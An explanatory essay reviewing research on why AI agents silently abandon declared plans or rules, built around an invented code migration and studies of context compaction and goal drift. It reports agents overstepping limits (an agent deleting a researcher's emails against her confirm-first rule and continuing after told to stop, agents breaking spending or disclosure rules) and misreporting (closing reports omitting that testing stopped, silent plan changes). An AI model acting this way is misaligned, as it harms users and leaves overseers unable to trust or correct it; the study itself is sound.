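# Forgetting, changing one's mind and weakness of will as explanations of unannounced drift in AI agents

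## Three explanations for a plan dropped without notice

An AI agent, as software engineers now commonly use the term, is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, calling a software tool to carry it out, reading the result and choosing again. Agents can work this way for hours with nobody watching each step. Sometimes an agent accepts a goal, plan or rule and later stops following it without saying so. This unannounced drift has at least three possible explanations, all familiar from human conduct. The agent may have forgotten the plan, changed its mind, or acted against a resolution that it still judged it should keep. Philosophers call the third akrasia and have traditionally identified it with weakness of will.

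In an invented case, a user asks a coding agent to move a 40-module program to a new version of its framework. At the start the agent writes, "I will run the full test suite after every module." The log contains a test run after each of the first 17 modules, but none after any later module. When the agent has finished module 40, it sends a closing report that lists the migrated modules and does not mention that the testing stopped.

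If the agent forgot, then by module 18 the sentence about the test suite was no longer reaching the process that chose its actions. The agent finished the module, saw that module 19 came next and began it without considering testing.

Suppose instead that the agent changed its mind. At module 18 it reconsidered its plan, noted that the test suite was slow and had found no faults in 17 runs, and concluded that compiling each module would catch the same faults in a fraction of the time. It then adopted this new plan without telling anyone.

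Weakness of will is a stranger explanation. In this case, the agent considered the test run at module 18, judged that it should do it, and went on to module 19 anyway, perhaps because its inclination to finish the list was stronger than that judgement.

All of these agents could leave the same log and closing report, and the quality of the finished program would not distinguish them either. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) similarly observes that when agents write a plan and then carry it out, final success alone cannot distinguish a poor plan from a good one that the agent executed unfaithfully. The example is realistic. *Empty Commitments* (2026), a study of promises that agents are unable to keep, cites work from the same year in which agents agreed to instructions about how to proceed and then broke them.

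### How a plan gets from one step to the next

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, similarly describes agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop" in *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (an LLM is a large language model). How the loop works matters for the diagnosis, and *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains it for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software around the model sends it a prompt containing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The software runs the call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model replies with a message and no tool call, which ends the turn.

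The context is the text that the model can read when it produces its next step. Codex sends every query as a self-contained request, so the model carries nothing over from module 17 to module 18 except what the software includes in the context again. A human programmer who forms a plan on Monday still has it, in some form, on Tuesday, but the coding agent has its plan at module 18 only to the extent that the context conveys it.

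The context also has a maximum size, called the context window, which Anthropic says large codebase migrations can exceed. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the software replaces the older context with a shorter version, generally a summary. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model writes the summary itself, keeping architectural decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details and discarding redundant tool output. A promise to test after every module does not clearly belong to any of these categories. Anthropic warns that overly aggressive compaction can lose details that only later turn out to matter. Codex compacts automatically once the conversation passes a set length, and the replacement includes an encrypted item, so someone reading the log later may be unable to check whether the promise survived.

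Many models also write a reasoning trace, which is text that works towards an action before the model takes it. This trace may not reveal a change of mind. In the log format that Bolin describes, the reasoning entry consists of a short summary and an encrypted body. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) also reports that a model's preferred action usually settles well before the trace states a choice.

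### Intentions and resolutions

An agent can drop a plan only if it had one, and the philosopher Michael Bratman has given the standard account of what having a plan involves. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), he treats an intention for the future as a distinct state, a commitment to act that does not reduce to wanting something and believing one can get it. He argues that such commitments are useful, even though people could decide everything when the time comes, because deliberation takes time and other resources, and because people need to coordinate with each other and with their later selves.

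One function of an intention is to shape other decisions. Bratman intends to fly home on Sunday, so he has to work out how to reach the airport. He also intends to meet a friend that afternoon, which rules out the afternoon limousine. The coding agent's intention would work in the same way. The agent would have to find out which command runs the full suite, and it couldn't migrate five modules in one sweep, because then it couldn't run the tests after each one.

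An intention has to be stable to be useful. Someone who has settled on a course is normally disposed not to reconsider it unless a relevant belief or desire changes, and Bratman counts this resistance as a defining feature of intention. The resistance has limits, and he distinguishes changes of belief by their effect on a prior intention. These distinctions apply easily to the agent's plan to test module 18. If the agent learns that the test suite no longer runs, it must reconsider, since it cannot rationally intend what it believes impossible. If a test run has just caught a serious bug, the agent has one more reason to test and no reason to reconsider. If the suite now takes twice as long to run, that might justify reconsidering but doesn't require it.

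Even then, Bratman argues, a reasonable agent will often keep going, because reconsidering the intention would also mean reworking other plans that depend on it. So an agent can reasonably act on an intention that it would, just as reasonably, have given up had it reconsidered. Habit, rather than deliberation, usually determines whether the agent reconsiders. Bratman makes an exception when changing course would obviously be worth the extra work. A reflective agent should then reconsider, unless it has special reason to distrust its own judgement. He conjectures that the designers of an artificial planner might do without this exception, since they can build in whatever policy of reconsideration works best over the long run.

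*Proactive AI* (2026) traces the line from Bratman's work to that of the computer scientists Cohen and Levesque, who formalised when a change of belief permits an agent to drop a goal. But a theory of permissible dropping does little to explain an agent that loses its plan without considering it. In *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, Makowski (2016) points to a note where Bratman (1987) assumes for simplicity that people abandon intentions only through some form of reconsideration, but concedes that in an earthquake he might just abandon his plan to play bridge. Forgetting is also an exception to this assumption, and it is too likely a cause of dropped plans in language model agents to leave out.

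A resolution is an intention formed partly to defeat inclinations someone expects to have later. Richard Holton, in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, describes someone who judges that it would be best to work this evening but knows that other things will look more attractive by then, so he decides now. "I will run the full test suite after every module" is an intention. It is also a resolution if the agent wrote it partly to resist the later temptation to skip a slow run.

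### Three questions about module 18

The explanations differ on three questions about the moment of departure, when the agent had finished module 18 and turned to module 19. Did the goal influence the agent's choice of action? Did the agent still endorse the goal? Was the departure intentional?

Here, a goal influenced an action if it made some difference to how the agent selected that action, even if other considerations outweighed it. The agent endorsed the plan if it judged at that moment that it should keep to it. A departure was intentional if the agent meant to skip the test run, rather than just doing something else instead.

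| | Did the goal influence the choice? | Did the agent still endorse it? | Was the departure intentional? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | No | Either is possible | No |
| Revision | Yes | No | Yes, under the new plan |
| Akrasia | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A person who forgets a dental appointment usually still thinks, if asked, that he should have gone. Similarly, an agent that forgot the test suite could still endorse the rule once reminded of it. Its approval had no effect at module 18 because nothing reminded it of the rule, so a later statement that testing was the right policy is not evidence of akrasia.

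One combination missing from the table is an ordinary mistake. An agent might remember the plan, endorse it, and run a command that tests a single folder, thinking it runs the full suite. The agent has departed from the plan unintentionally, without forgetting or revising it.

The restriction to module 18 is deliberate because, if the agent revised its plan there, the old plan may have no influence by module 30. An observer who looked only at module 30 would then wrongly conclude that the agent had forgotten. A single run can also contain more than one kind of departure. For example, the agent could forget the plan at module 18, notice the gap at module 24, and decide that going back is not worth the time. Forgetting then explains the first six modules of the departure, and revision explains the rest.

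Revision covers both good and bad changes of mind, including giving up a resolution too readily, which Holton counts as weakness of will. Software can make it easy to revise a plan silently. In Codex, the model updates its task plan with a tool that requires the new plan but makes an explanation optional.

### What "the goal was in memory" can mean

The agent may have forgotten the sentence about the test suite even if someone investigating the migration finds it in a notes file or in the context at module 18, because "in memory" can mean several things. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) distinguishes three conditions for the case of belief. A system contains a piece of information if someone could in principle recover it by examining the system's internal states. The system's process for keeping or abandoning conclusions uses the information if it shapes which conclusions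 survive. The information is available to the system's self-assessment if it shapes the system's judgements about whether those conclusions are justified.

The same distinctions apply to plans, with choice of action replacing belief and self-report replacing self-assessment. At module 18, the model's internal states might carry a trace of the testing rule that an outside observer could detect, even though the rule has no influence on the agent's choice of next action. In that case the agent has forgotten the rule despite the trace. Or the rule might influence the choice, as it would if the agent weighed it and set it aside, without affecting the closing report. The agent may also fail to recall the rule at module 18 but quote it word for word when the user asks, "What did you say about testing?", because the question prompts it to look for the rule and nothing did so earlier. An agent's effective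 memory is the stored information that influences what it does next, and only the loss of a goal from effective memory counts as forgetting.

Orgad and colleagues found such a gap in an experiment, cited by Agolli, on one model and one set of questions. Classifiers trained on the model's internal states separated its right answers from its wrong ones with a score of 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's own verdicts on its answers scored 0.74, so its internal states held more information about its errors than its verdicts did. The experiment covered only the correctness of answers and does not show that a forgotten plan leaves a similar trace.

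*Bridging Thought and Action* (2026) tests several versions of a robot-control agent. One version writes its task plan to a persistent scratchpad, but the plan does not constrain its choice of tools. Another keeps the same kind of plan and makes each tool call conditional on it. The paper reports that, over 20 trials per task, this constraint was critical for reliable success on long, multi-stage navigation tasks. An observer who checked only that a plan was stored, and not whether it was used, could not have told the two versions apart. The result suggests that having a written plan was not enough for reliable success on these tasks, but it does not prove that the unconstrained agent ignored its scratchpad.

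### The user's rule and the agent's own resolution

In the example, the agent wrote the testing rule itself. Suppose the user had instead told it to run the full test suite after every module. The log could look much the same, but the possible explanations would change. An agent may know what the user wants without judging that it should do it. If it then skips the tests, it is disobedient or indifferent. It is not akratic, because it acts against the user's judgement rather than its own, and if it never adopted a plan to run the tests, it has not revised one either.

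Research on software agents has long used the word "commitment" in two senses. *Empty Commitments* recounts that theorists first used it for an agent's persistence in its own intentions and later for a social relation between one agent and another. An agent that replies "Understood" has arguably made a commitment in the social sense, and the user may hold it to its word. The reply alone is weak evidence that the agent has also formed an intention, since a model may produce an agreeable sentence that has no effect on what it does later.

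Bratman's account suggests that accepting an instruction amounts to forming an intention when the agent works out how to comply, rejects options that would conflict with the rule, and treats the matter as settled without fresh prompting. The first 17 test runs are evidence of such an intention, though a model that merely continued a pattern in its context would produce them too. A resolution also requires something that ties the rule to expected temptation. An agent that answers, "The suite will get slower as we go, and I will run it anyway," has come much closer to forming a resolution than an agent that repeats the instruction back.

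### Different causes, different repairs

The cause matters because a fix that works for one can be useless for another. If the coding agent forgot the plan, someone has to put it back where it can influence the agent's choice. Anthropic recommends that agents keep notes outside the context window and load them back in later. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes LongHorizon-Harness, a system that stores the state of the task outside the model's context and updates it with facts checked against the environment.

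Notes of this sort do little for an agent that changed its mind, because it would read the old plan and set it aside again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that plans go stale on long tasks, so forbidding revision would be a poor answer. One control in that study is a task contract, fixed when the work begins, which records the intended outcome, the required evidence and the limits of the agent's authority. The plan can then change while the criteria for acceptable work stay the same. If the contract had listed a full test run per module as required evidence, the agent could have reordered the migration but could not have decided on its own to replace the tests with compilation. The agent should have to report any change of plan on matters the contract leaves open.

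Neither measure would obviously help against akrasia, because the agent already has the plan in view and already agrees with it. The remaining option is to constrain the action itself, for instance with software that keeps module 19 locked until the test suite has run. This would have kept the tests going whatever the cause, but it would also have blocked the change of plan even if the change was a good one.

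Agolli warns that two agents can each keep a conclusion that their own self-assessment rejects, and look the same in doing so, yet need different corrections. An auditing agent that believes an invoice was paid twice because two entries share an identifier should give up that conclusion if identifiers in the ledger are not unique. An agent that has soundly inferred that a piece of software is vulnerable, but whose self-assessment rejects the inference because of a misleading warning, should keep the conclusion and correct the assessment. Similarly, an engineer who sees only that testing stopped after module 17 cannot tell whether the agent should have continued, and may enforce a plan that it was right to abandon.

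## Forgetting when the instruction is deleted from the context

The coding agent may have stopped testing after module 17 because its software compacted the context into a summary at that point. If the summary listed the finished and remaining modules but omitted the instruction to run the test suite, the same model began module 18 without that instruction in its context. This is the simplest way for an agent to forget a rule, and several research groups measured it in 2026.

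### How compaction deletes a rule

In *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compaction starts once the history fills a certain fraction of the context window. The software's designers choose that fraction, and *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual figure at 90 to 95%.

The software then asks a model, usually the one doing the task, to write the summary. In OpenCode, the open-source coding agent that Salle and colleagues used, the request covers what the agent has done, which files it is changing, what comes next, and any constraints or preferences "that should persist". The software discards the old history and starts a new context with the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), the summary and an instruction to continue. After that, the agent can see a rule from the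 old conversation only if the summary restates it or the agent finds it elsewhere, such as in a file.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gives the example of an office assistant with a rule against emailing anyone outside the company. Early in the session, someone asks it to send a draft contract to an outside lawyer, and it refuses. Several thousand tokens later, the software compacts the history into a summary that describes the task but omits the rule. When the same request arrives again, the assistant sends the contract.

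Rules in the system prompt usually survive, because the software does not compact that prompt. Chen gave three models the same rules through different channels. Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the rule was a user's instruction, by 45 when it was a memory entry and by 33 when it came from a tool, but not at all when it was in the system prompt. The coding agent's promise to test after every module was part of the conversation, so it was probably as likely to be lost as a user's instruction, although Chen did not test agents' own promises.

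### An inbox and a confirm-first rule

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to." Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* recounts that the agent trashed or archived hundreds of emails without her approval, and that she had to run to its host computer to shut it down.

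Yue said that the instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost the instruction. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, also reports the incident and that she called it a "rookie mistake". The explanation is plausible but is Yue's own, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes it to her. She also doubted part of it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had deleted all the instructions to "be proactive" that she could find, and wondered whether she had missed one. Losing the original instruction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after she told it to stop.

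When Yue later asked whether it remembered her rule, the agent replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Her question had just restated the rule, so the reply does not show that the agent had the rule in its context while deleting emails. The agent then wrote the rule into a memory file. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* notes that such a file survives compaction.

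Wang and colleagues ran a similar task 100 times with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, a scripted message told it to continue but did not authorise any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped the instruction (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it (8%).

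The message to continue might itself have encouraged some deletions, so the researchers reran the sessions from the same summaries and mailboxes but restated the instruction in that message. Sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. The missing instruction thus explains much of the effect, but the remaining 13 sessions show that an agent can also break a rule that is in its context.

### Removing and restoring the rule

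Chen tested the effect on a wider range of rules and models. In each of nine tasks, the agent received a rule, worked through a long series of harmless requests, and then got a request that it would naturally complete by breaking the rule. Five of the rules were company policies, such as a $100 spending limit, which a model would have no particular reason to follow unless told to. The other four prohibited things that models often refuse to do anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number. A program checked the agent's final tool call for the prohibited effect.

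Seven models attempted each task three times under each of seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes, or 189 per condition. The violation rate was 0% when the rule was in an uncompacted context. After compaction it was 30%, ranging by model from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. When Chen never stated the rule, the models took the prohibited action 47% of the time. An agent that loses a rule may therefore still happen to do something permissible.

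Violations depended on whether the rule survived the summary. Across five of the models, the violation rate was 0% in the 90 episodes where it survived and 38% in the 315 where it did not. In some of these episodes, Chen simulated an adversary interfering with the context, so not all of them represent ordinary compaction. The split also depends on a language model's judgement of whether each summary kept the rule, but when Chen had three other models re-score 81 compaction episodes, their majority verdicts gave almost the same result, 0% against 40%.

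This could still be just a correlation, for instance if models that write careful summaries also act more carefully. A further test on GLM-5.1 makes that unlikely. The model committed violations 60% of the time when Chen gave it a summary without the rule, but 0% of the time when Chen restored the rule to the same summary. The rate was also 0% when the model could read the rule in an uncompressed context of 5,900 tokens, so length alone does not explain the violations, at least in a context this fairly short.

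This test changed only whether the rule was present, so it shows that the rule's absence caused the violations. The result also fits forgetting better than a change of mind, since the agent complied once it could read the rule again. When the software reinserted the rule word for word after every compaction, the violation rate fell to 0% for all seven models, not only GLM-5.1.

The 30% figure is a poor guide to how often this happens in ordinary use, because Chen deliberately made the summaries short. When the limit was raised from 15 words to 300, the share of rules that survived rose from 23% to 88%, and violations fell from 28% to 7%. Compaction raised violations of company policies by 50 percentage points, but violations of the other four rules by only 6. A model that has lost a rule against disclosing personal data will usually refuse anyway because of its training, so the loss may never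 show in its behaviour.

### Which instructions disappear

Salle and colleagues studied compaction in longer, more realistic tasks. In one of their benchmarks, ProgramBench, an agent has to rebuild a program that it can run without seeing the source code. Under the task prompt, the agent must not copy the original program or use the internet, and must write an original implementation. These three rules appear once, in the first message.

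The first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, even though the summarisation prompt explicitly asked for constraints. By the tenth compaction, the average was 1.93. Losses can accumulate because each summary draws on the previous one and nothing restores a dropped rule. The mix of models may also explain part of the increase. The two GPT models often compacted more frequently than Claude Opus 4.6, so they produced more of the later summaries. They also omitted more rules per summary, averaging 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex and 1.76 for GPT-5.4, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6.

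The researchers also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had stated 269 constraints before a compaction. The next summary preserved 81% of them. It lost 6.2% of feature requirements (what to build), but 35.9% of process instructions (how to work) and 36.8% of scope exclusions (what to leave alone). With a second judge model, the overall loss was 24.5% rather than 19%, but the contrast between feature requirements and the other two categories was the same.

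Salle and colleagues suggest that a summariser focuses on what the agent needs to continue, while some rules are needed only to continue correctly. Process instructions are also harder to recover from files than feature requirements. An agent that loses a feature requirement may be able to recover it from the code it has already written, but it can rarely tell from finished code that the user wanted a review between stages. Similarly, if the user said "Run the full test suite after every module", 17 migrated modules would not necessarily show that the agent had tested each one.

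Wang and colleagues also found that process rules fared worst, but they found much heavier losses overall. The summarisers they tested kept only 17% of the constraints they inserted into long histories. No summariser kept more than 28.6% of 126 constraints taken from real GitHub issues, so the artificial constraints don't fully explain the losses. They tested mostly open-weight models, along with two methods that shorten text without writing a summary, so the figures may reflect those summarisers more than compaction in general.

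### Whether agents break the rules they lose

A missing rule only matters if the agent later has an opportunity to break it. Salle and colleagues measured how often agents broke rules after compaction on ProgramBench, counting each pairing of a compaction and a rule as a separate case and excluding runs that had broken a rule before their first compaction. Agents broke the rule before the next compaction in 23 of 3,940 cases where it was missing from the summary (0.6%) and in 3 of 1,040 where it was still there (0.3%). All 26 violations involved the ban on internet access.

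The difference was in the same direction in the real coding sessions. Agents violated 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that became relevant again (29%), compared with 26 of 137 preserved ones (19%). Neither difference is statistically significant, and Salle and colleagues do not claim that dropping constraints caused violations.

These results are compatible with Chen's much larger effect, because Chen followed every compaction with a request that tempted the agent to break the rule, whereas half of the constraints that disappeared from the real sessions never came up again. Together, the studies suggest that deletion is common and can cause violations, but usually does no visible harm. A rule that applies at every step, like the promise to test each module, would be an exception, because the agent could break it almost immediately.

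### Diagnosing deletion

Deletion is the easiest cause of drift to establish because the evidence is in readable text, so no one has to infer anything about the model's internal states. Someone with a complete log can check that the rule was in the context before compaction and missing afterwards, and can find when the agent first departed from it.

The investigator has to check everything the model could read. A rule missing from the summary may survive in the system prompt, in a recent message the software kept, or in a notes file the agent reopened. Codex's encrypted item may prevent a complete check.

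Deletion can explain a departure from an instruction only if the deletion came first. On two ProgramBench tasks, Salle and colleagues found that in 10 of the 12 runs where Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule, it first did so before any compaction, so deletion could not have caused those first violations. If the departure came after the deletion, the investigator can rerun the step several times with the missing sentence restored, as Chen did. If the agent then follows the rule, the sentence's absence very likely caused the departure.

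Once established, this also explains the agent's silence. To report that it had stopped testing, the coding agent would have had to compare its work with its promise, which was no longer in its context when it wrote the closing report. The report misled the user, but the agent was not concealing a departure it knew about. This would not excuse an agent that skipped the tests for modules 16 and 17 while the promise was still in its context and lost the promise only afterwards.

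### Motivated forgetting

The model that writes the summary is often the one the rule constrains, so a rule may drop out partly because it is inconvenient. This would be motivated forgetting. People sometimes do something similar, as when a man who dreads the dentist throws away his appointment card and then really forgets to go.

Rules do disappear without any such motive. One method that Wang and colleagues tested keeps only the five most recent turns of the conversation. It retained almost none of the rules from the start of the history, and it involves no model that could have a motive to drop them.

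Chen varied the model that wrote the summary separately from the model that acted on it, using the five company-policy tasks and 15 episodes per combination. The table gives the violation rates.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acted | GLM acted | Claude acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

The choice of summariser clearly affected how often agents broke the rule. GLM committed violations in 7% of episodes after its own summaries and in 53% after DeepSeek's. The acting model also mattered, since the rates after a DeepSeek summary ranged from 33% to 93% depending on which model acted. Chen's conclusion that violations depend on the summariser and not on the agent is therefore a little too strong. GLM had no part in writing DeepSeek's summaries, so a wish by GLM to escape the rule cannot explain why the rule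 was missing from them. The result does not rule out a motive in DeepSeek, which might favour finishing the task over preserving rules no matter which model acts next.

Salle and colleagues raise the possibility that an agent already breaking a rule has little incentive to restate it. In that case, cheating would cause the loss of the rule, rather than the loss causing the cheating. Their comparison of models gives this little support, since Claude Opus 4.6 had the most runs with violations before the first compaction but omitted the fewest rules from its summaries. Comparing summaries from cheating and honest runs of the same model would be a better test.

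An experiment could test for motive more directly by comparing inconvenient rules with neutral rules of equal length. In half of the migrations, the user might write, "Run the full test suite after every module; it takes forty minutes." In the other half, the user would write "forty seconds" instead, and the suite would be that fast. The experimenter would then count how often each rule appeared in the summary.

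The experimenter would also have to control for other things that affect whether a rule survives. Wang and colleagues found that most summarisers kept a rule more often when it came late in the history, and that repeating it helped too. With one summariser, labelling the rule as important raised retention from 9% to 22%. Both rules should therefore appear in the same place and with the same emphasis. The agent should also have run the tests equally often before compaction, since every run leaves a reminder in the history.

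If the slow rule disappeared more often, its inconvenience would be contributing to the loss. But the summariser might have no motive and might just treat slow steps as less relevant to finishing the work. To distinguish these possibilities, the experimenter could tell some summarisers that they will continue the migration and others that a different agent will take over. If the slow rule disappeared more often only among summarisers told they would continue, that would be much better evidence of a motive.

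Even then, the agent at module 18 would have forgotten the rule. Its earlier decision to leave the rule out of the summary would have to be diagnosed separately, as a change of mind or as weakness of will. The agent's silence would need an explanation after all, because it still had the rule in its context when it wrote the summary.

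## Forgetting when the instruction is present but no longer guides action

Suppose the software never compacted the coding agent's context. At module 18, the sentence "I will run the full test suite after every module" was still in the context, but the agent went on to module 19 without testing. It may still have forgotten the rule, if the sentence was no longer in its effective memory.

### Slips and goal neglect

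A woman means to post a letter on her way to work but walks past the postbox with it in her bag because she is following her usual route. Philosophers and psychologists call this a slip. She has not decided to keep the letter, and no stronger desire has overcome her judgement. If a colleague asks whether she had any errands that morning, she will remember the letter at once.

The psychologist John Duncan and his colleagues studied a more persistent failure, which they named goal neglect. *Towards Validation of a New Computerised Test of Goal Neglect* quotes their definition of it as "disregard of a task requirement even though it has been understood and remembered". The person feels as though the requirement has slipped their mind.

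*Binet's Error* describes Duncan's test, in which participants see a rapid series of letters and digits in pairs. They must report only the letters on one side and switch sides when a cue appears. The experimenters check that everyone understands and remembers these instructions, yet participants often fail to follow them. According to *Inattention, Working Memory, and Goal Neglect in a Community Sample*, participants who neglect a rule can state it but make no attempt to follow it. Duncan's group developed the test for patients with frontal lobe damage, then found the same failure in a sample of the general population.

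*The effect of high-frequency rTMS over left DLPFC and fluid abilities* summarises Duncan's explanation, in which a person has to turn the instructions into goals and keep them accessible throughout the task in a "task model". The model's capacity is limited, so as the instructions grow more complex, some of them drop out or receive the wrong weight. *The role of prefrontal cortex in cognitive control and executive function* sets out the related proposal that more automatic responses take over when a goal is inactive. For the coding agent, the automatic response after finishing one module might be to open the next.

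These experiments show that someone can know a rule well enough to state it without it affecting what they do. Language models may fail for a different reason, because Duncan's participants had to hold the instructions in memory, whereas a model can read them again at every step.

### Models that can state the rule they break

Language models show the same outward pattern. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, gave seven models a standing rule, such as answering in exactly three bullet points, and followed it with questions that invited a different kind of answer. They then started two runs from the same saved point in the conversation, asking the next ordinary question in one and asking the model to restate the rule in the other.

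In 88.6% of cases where a model broke the rule in the first run, it could still restate the rule in the second. Gemini-3.1-Pro accounted for more than half of the violations, but the figure was still 84.4% without that model.

Zhu and Yuan define forgetting as being unable to recover the rule, so they conclude that these failures are mostly not forgetting. Their result doesn't settle whether the rule was in effective memory. Unlike the ordinary question, the request to restate the rule directed the models to look for it. They could retrieve the rule when asked, but it may have played no part in the answers that broke it.

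### How a rule can lose its influence

A language model uses its whole context to produce each word, but some parts of the context affect the result far more than others. The mechanism that weights these parts is called attention. Three things could reduce the influence of a rule that is still in the context.

The agent may stop following a rule because it is too far back in the context. Earlier research cited by Zhu and Yuan found that models use information in the middle of a long prompt less well than information near the beginning or end. By module 18, the coding agent's promise might be followed by thousands of lines of code and test output.

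Other text may also compete with the rule. If the recent context is full of compiler errors and lists 22 unfinished modules, the model has plenty to act on that is unrelated to testing.

The agent may instead be imitating its own recent steps. Its context is largely a record of what it has just done, and language models tend to continue patterns. In the migration, imitation should at first have kept the agent testing, because the context contained 17 examples of finishing a module and then testing it. Imitation explains why the agent never resumed testing much better than it explains why the agent stopped. After the agent skipped the test for module 18, its most recent example was of moving on without a test, and every further module added another.

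### One prohibition in a debugging session

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports 4,416 trials on 12 models, which tested which rules agents keep following through a long session. In each trial, an agent investigated a simulated software failure. At the second turn, it read a policy file with eight rules about the form of its answers. Three required something, such as an incident number in every response, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points or the word "however". After a few specific requests, the user just told the agent to continue. At a chosen point between turn 5 and turn 25, the user asked for a detailed summary of the incident, and a program checked the summary against all eight rules.

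Mistral Large 3's compliance with the ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, but the model included the required incident number in every summary. Gamage concludes that models follow prohibitions less as the context grows but continue to follow requirements.

The data support a narrower conclusion. Compliance with some rules clearly declines while compliance with others in the same file does not, but the difference may not depend on whether a rule requires or prohibits something. At turn 16, Mistral's compliance with the other four prohibitions was still between 77% and 100%, although its compliance with the ban on code blocks later fell to 53%. Qwen 3.5 was required to end each response with an audit marker, but did so in fewer than half of its summaries at every depth. It kept to every prohibition except the one on bullet points at least 90% of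 the time. Gamage has results for individual rules from only four of the 12 models, and one of those, Gemma 4 31B, broke almost no rules at any point.

Gamage favors the explanation that accumulating text draws attention away from the policy file, but the study did not measure attention, so this remains a hypothesis. Gamage also discusses the alternative that agents imitate their own earlier responses. An agent that includes the incident number leaves itself an example to copy later. Avoiding bullet points leaves no comparable example, and using them leaves an example of breaking the rule. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because each agent continued from its own earlier responses.

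Some trials added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens, to see whether extra material would reduce compliance with the rules. Gamage also tested two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, with filler descriptions of similar length that were unrelated to cloud operations. Length alone accounted for 38% of the added failures in Gemini and none in Llama, which suggests that the content of the added text mattered more than its length. In Mistral, which was not tested with the filler, the tool descriptions lowered compliance with the bullet-point rule from 73% to 50% at turn 5 but made no difference at turn 10, where compliance was 53% with or without them.

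The study also does not show that Mistral could still state the rule it was breaking. The only question the user asked after the summary was how many seconds had passed between two events in the logs. This tested whether the model could still find timestamps and subtract them, which an agent could have done without any access to the policy file.

### A trading agent and its own record

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment that tested distance and imitation separately. The researchers put four models from 2024 in charge of a simulated investment portfolio. In one version, the system prompt gave the agent the goal of minimising carbon emissions, but instructed it to maximise profits first, until the fund reached a certain size. The agent had to notice when the fund reached that size, start buying low-emission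 stocks and sell the others. The researchers scored drift from 0 to 1 by comparing the agent's investments with those of an agent that had pursued low emissions from the start.

Drift increased with the length of the profit phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always bought the right stocks, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, though in the hardest conditions it was slightly slow to sell the old ones.

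To test whether drift came from the goal being far back in the context, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower than after a real profit phase, except in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which still often failed to sell its old stocks. Distance alone therefore did not explain most of the drift.

To test imitation, the researchers kept the user's messages from the profit phase but replaced everything the agent had said and done with random strings. Agents drifted more when the context contained more of these strings, and the models that had drifted most in the original experiment tended to be the most affected. Most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the result "only suggestive".

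The random strings are useful as a test because they contain no argument for profits and no hint that the fund's managers want something new, so an agent that responds with more nonsense can only be copying. But an agent writing nonsense also can't operate the trading tools, so it scores as drifting whatever its goal. The test therefore shows how readily a model copies its own record, without establishing that copying caused the original drift.

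Other content in the record, besides actions, may also matter. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it took over after Claude 3.5 Sonnet had completed the profit phase. Sonnet bought some of the wrong stocks after taking over from GPT-4o mini, which it never did after its own profit phase. Both records showed an agent pursuing profits, so the examples of contrary action were similar. The researchers' explanation is that Sonnet's reasoning kept mentioning the final goal, which reminded the next model of it. Most of the individual differences were again not significant.

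At the end of each run in which the agents also faced pressure to keep pursuing profits, the researchers asked them what goal they were following. Sonnet never named the wrong goal, but GPT-4o mini did in a large majority of its runs. This error does not look like goal neglect, because Duncan's participants could correctly state the instruction they failed to follow. GPT-4o mini may have inferred its goal from what it had been doing, or it may have come to accept the case for profits.

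### Drift inherited from another agent

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They told the agents to maximise profits and sent them a stream of messages urging them to care about the environment. Over 30 steps the newer models showed almost no drift. GPT-4o-mini, which they included for comparison, drifted as before.

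The researchers then took the record of one run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and had each of the other models continue it for ten steps. The system prompt still set profit as the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had withstood the same pressure from the start, continued GPT-4o-mini's environmental investments. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to pursuing profit. The versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash that reason before acting usually identified the right goal but did not fully act on it.

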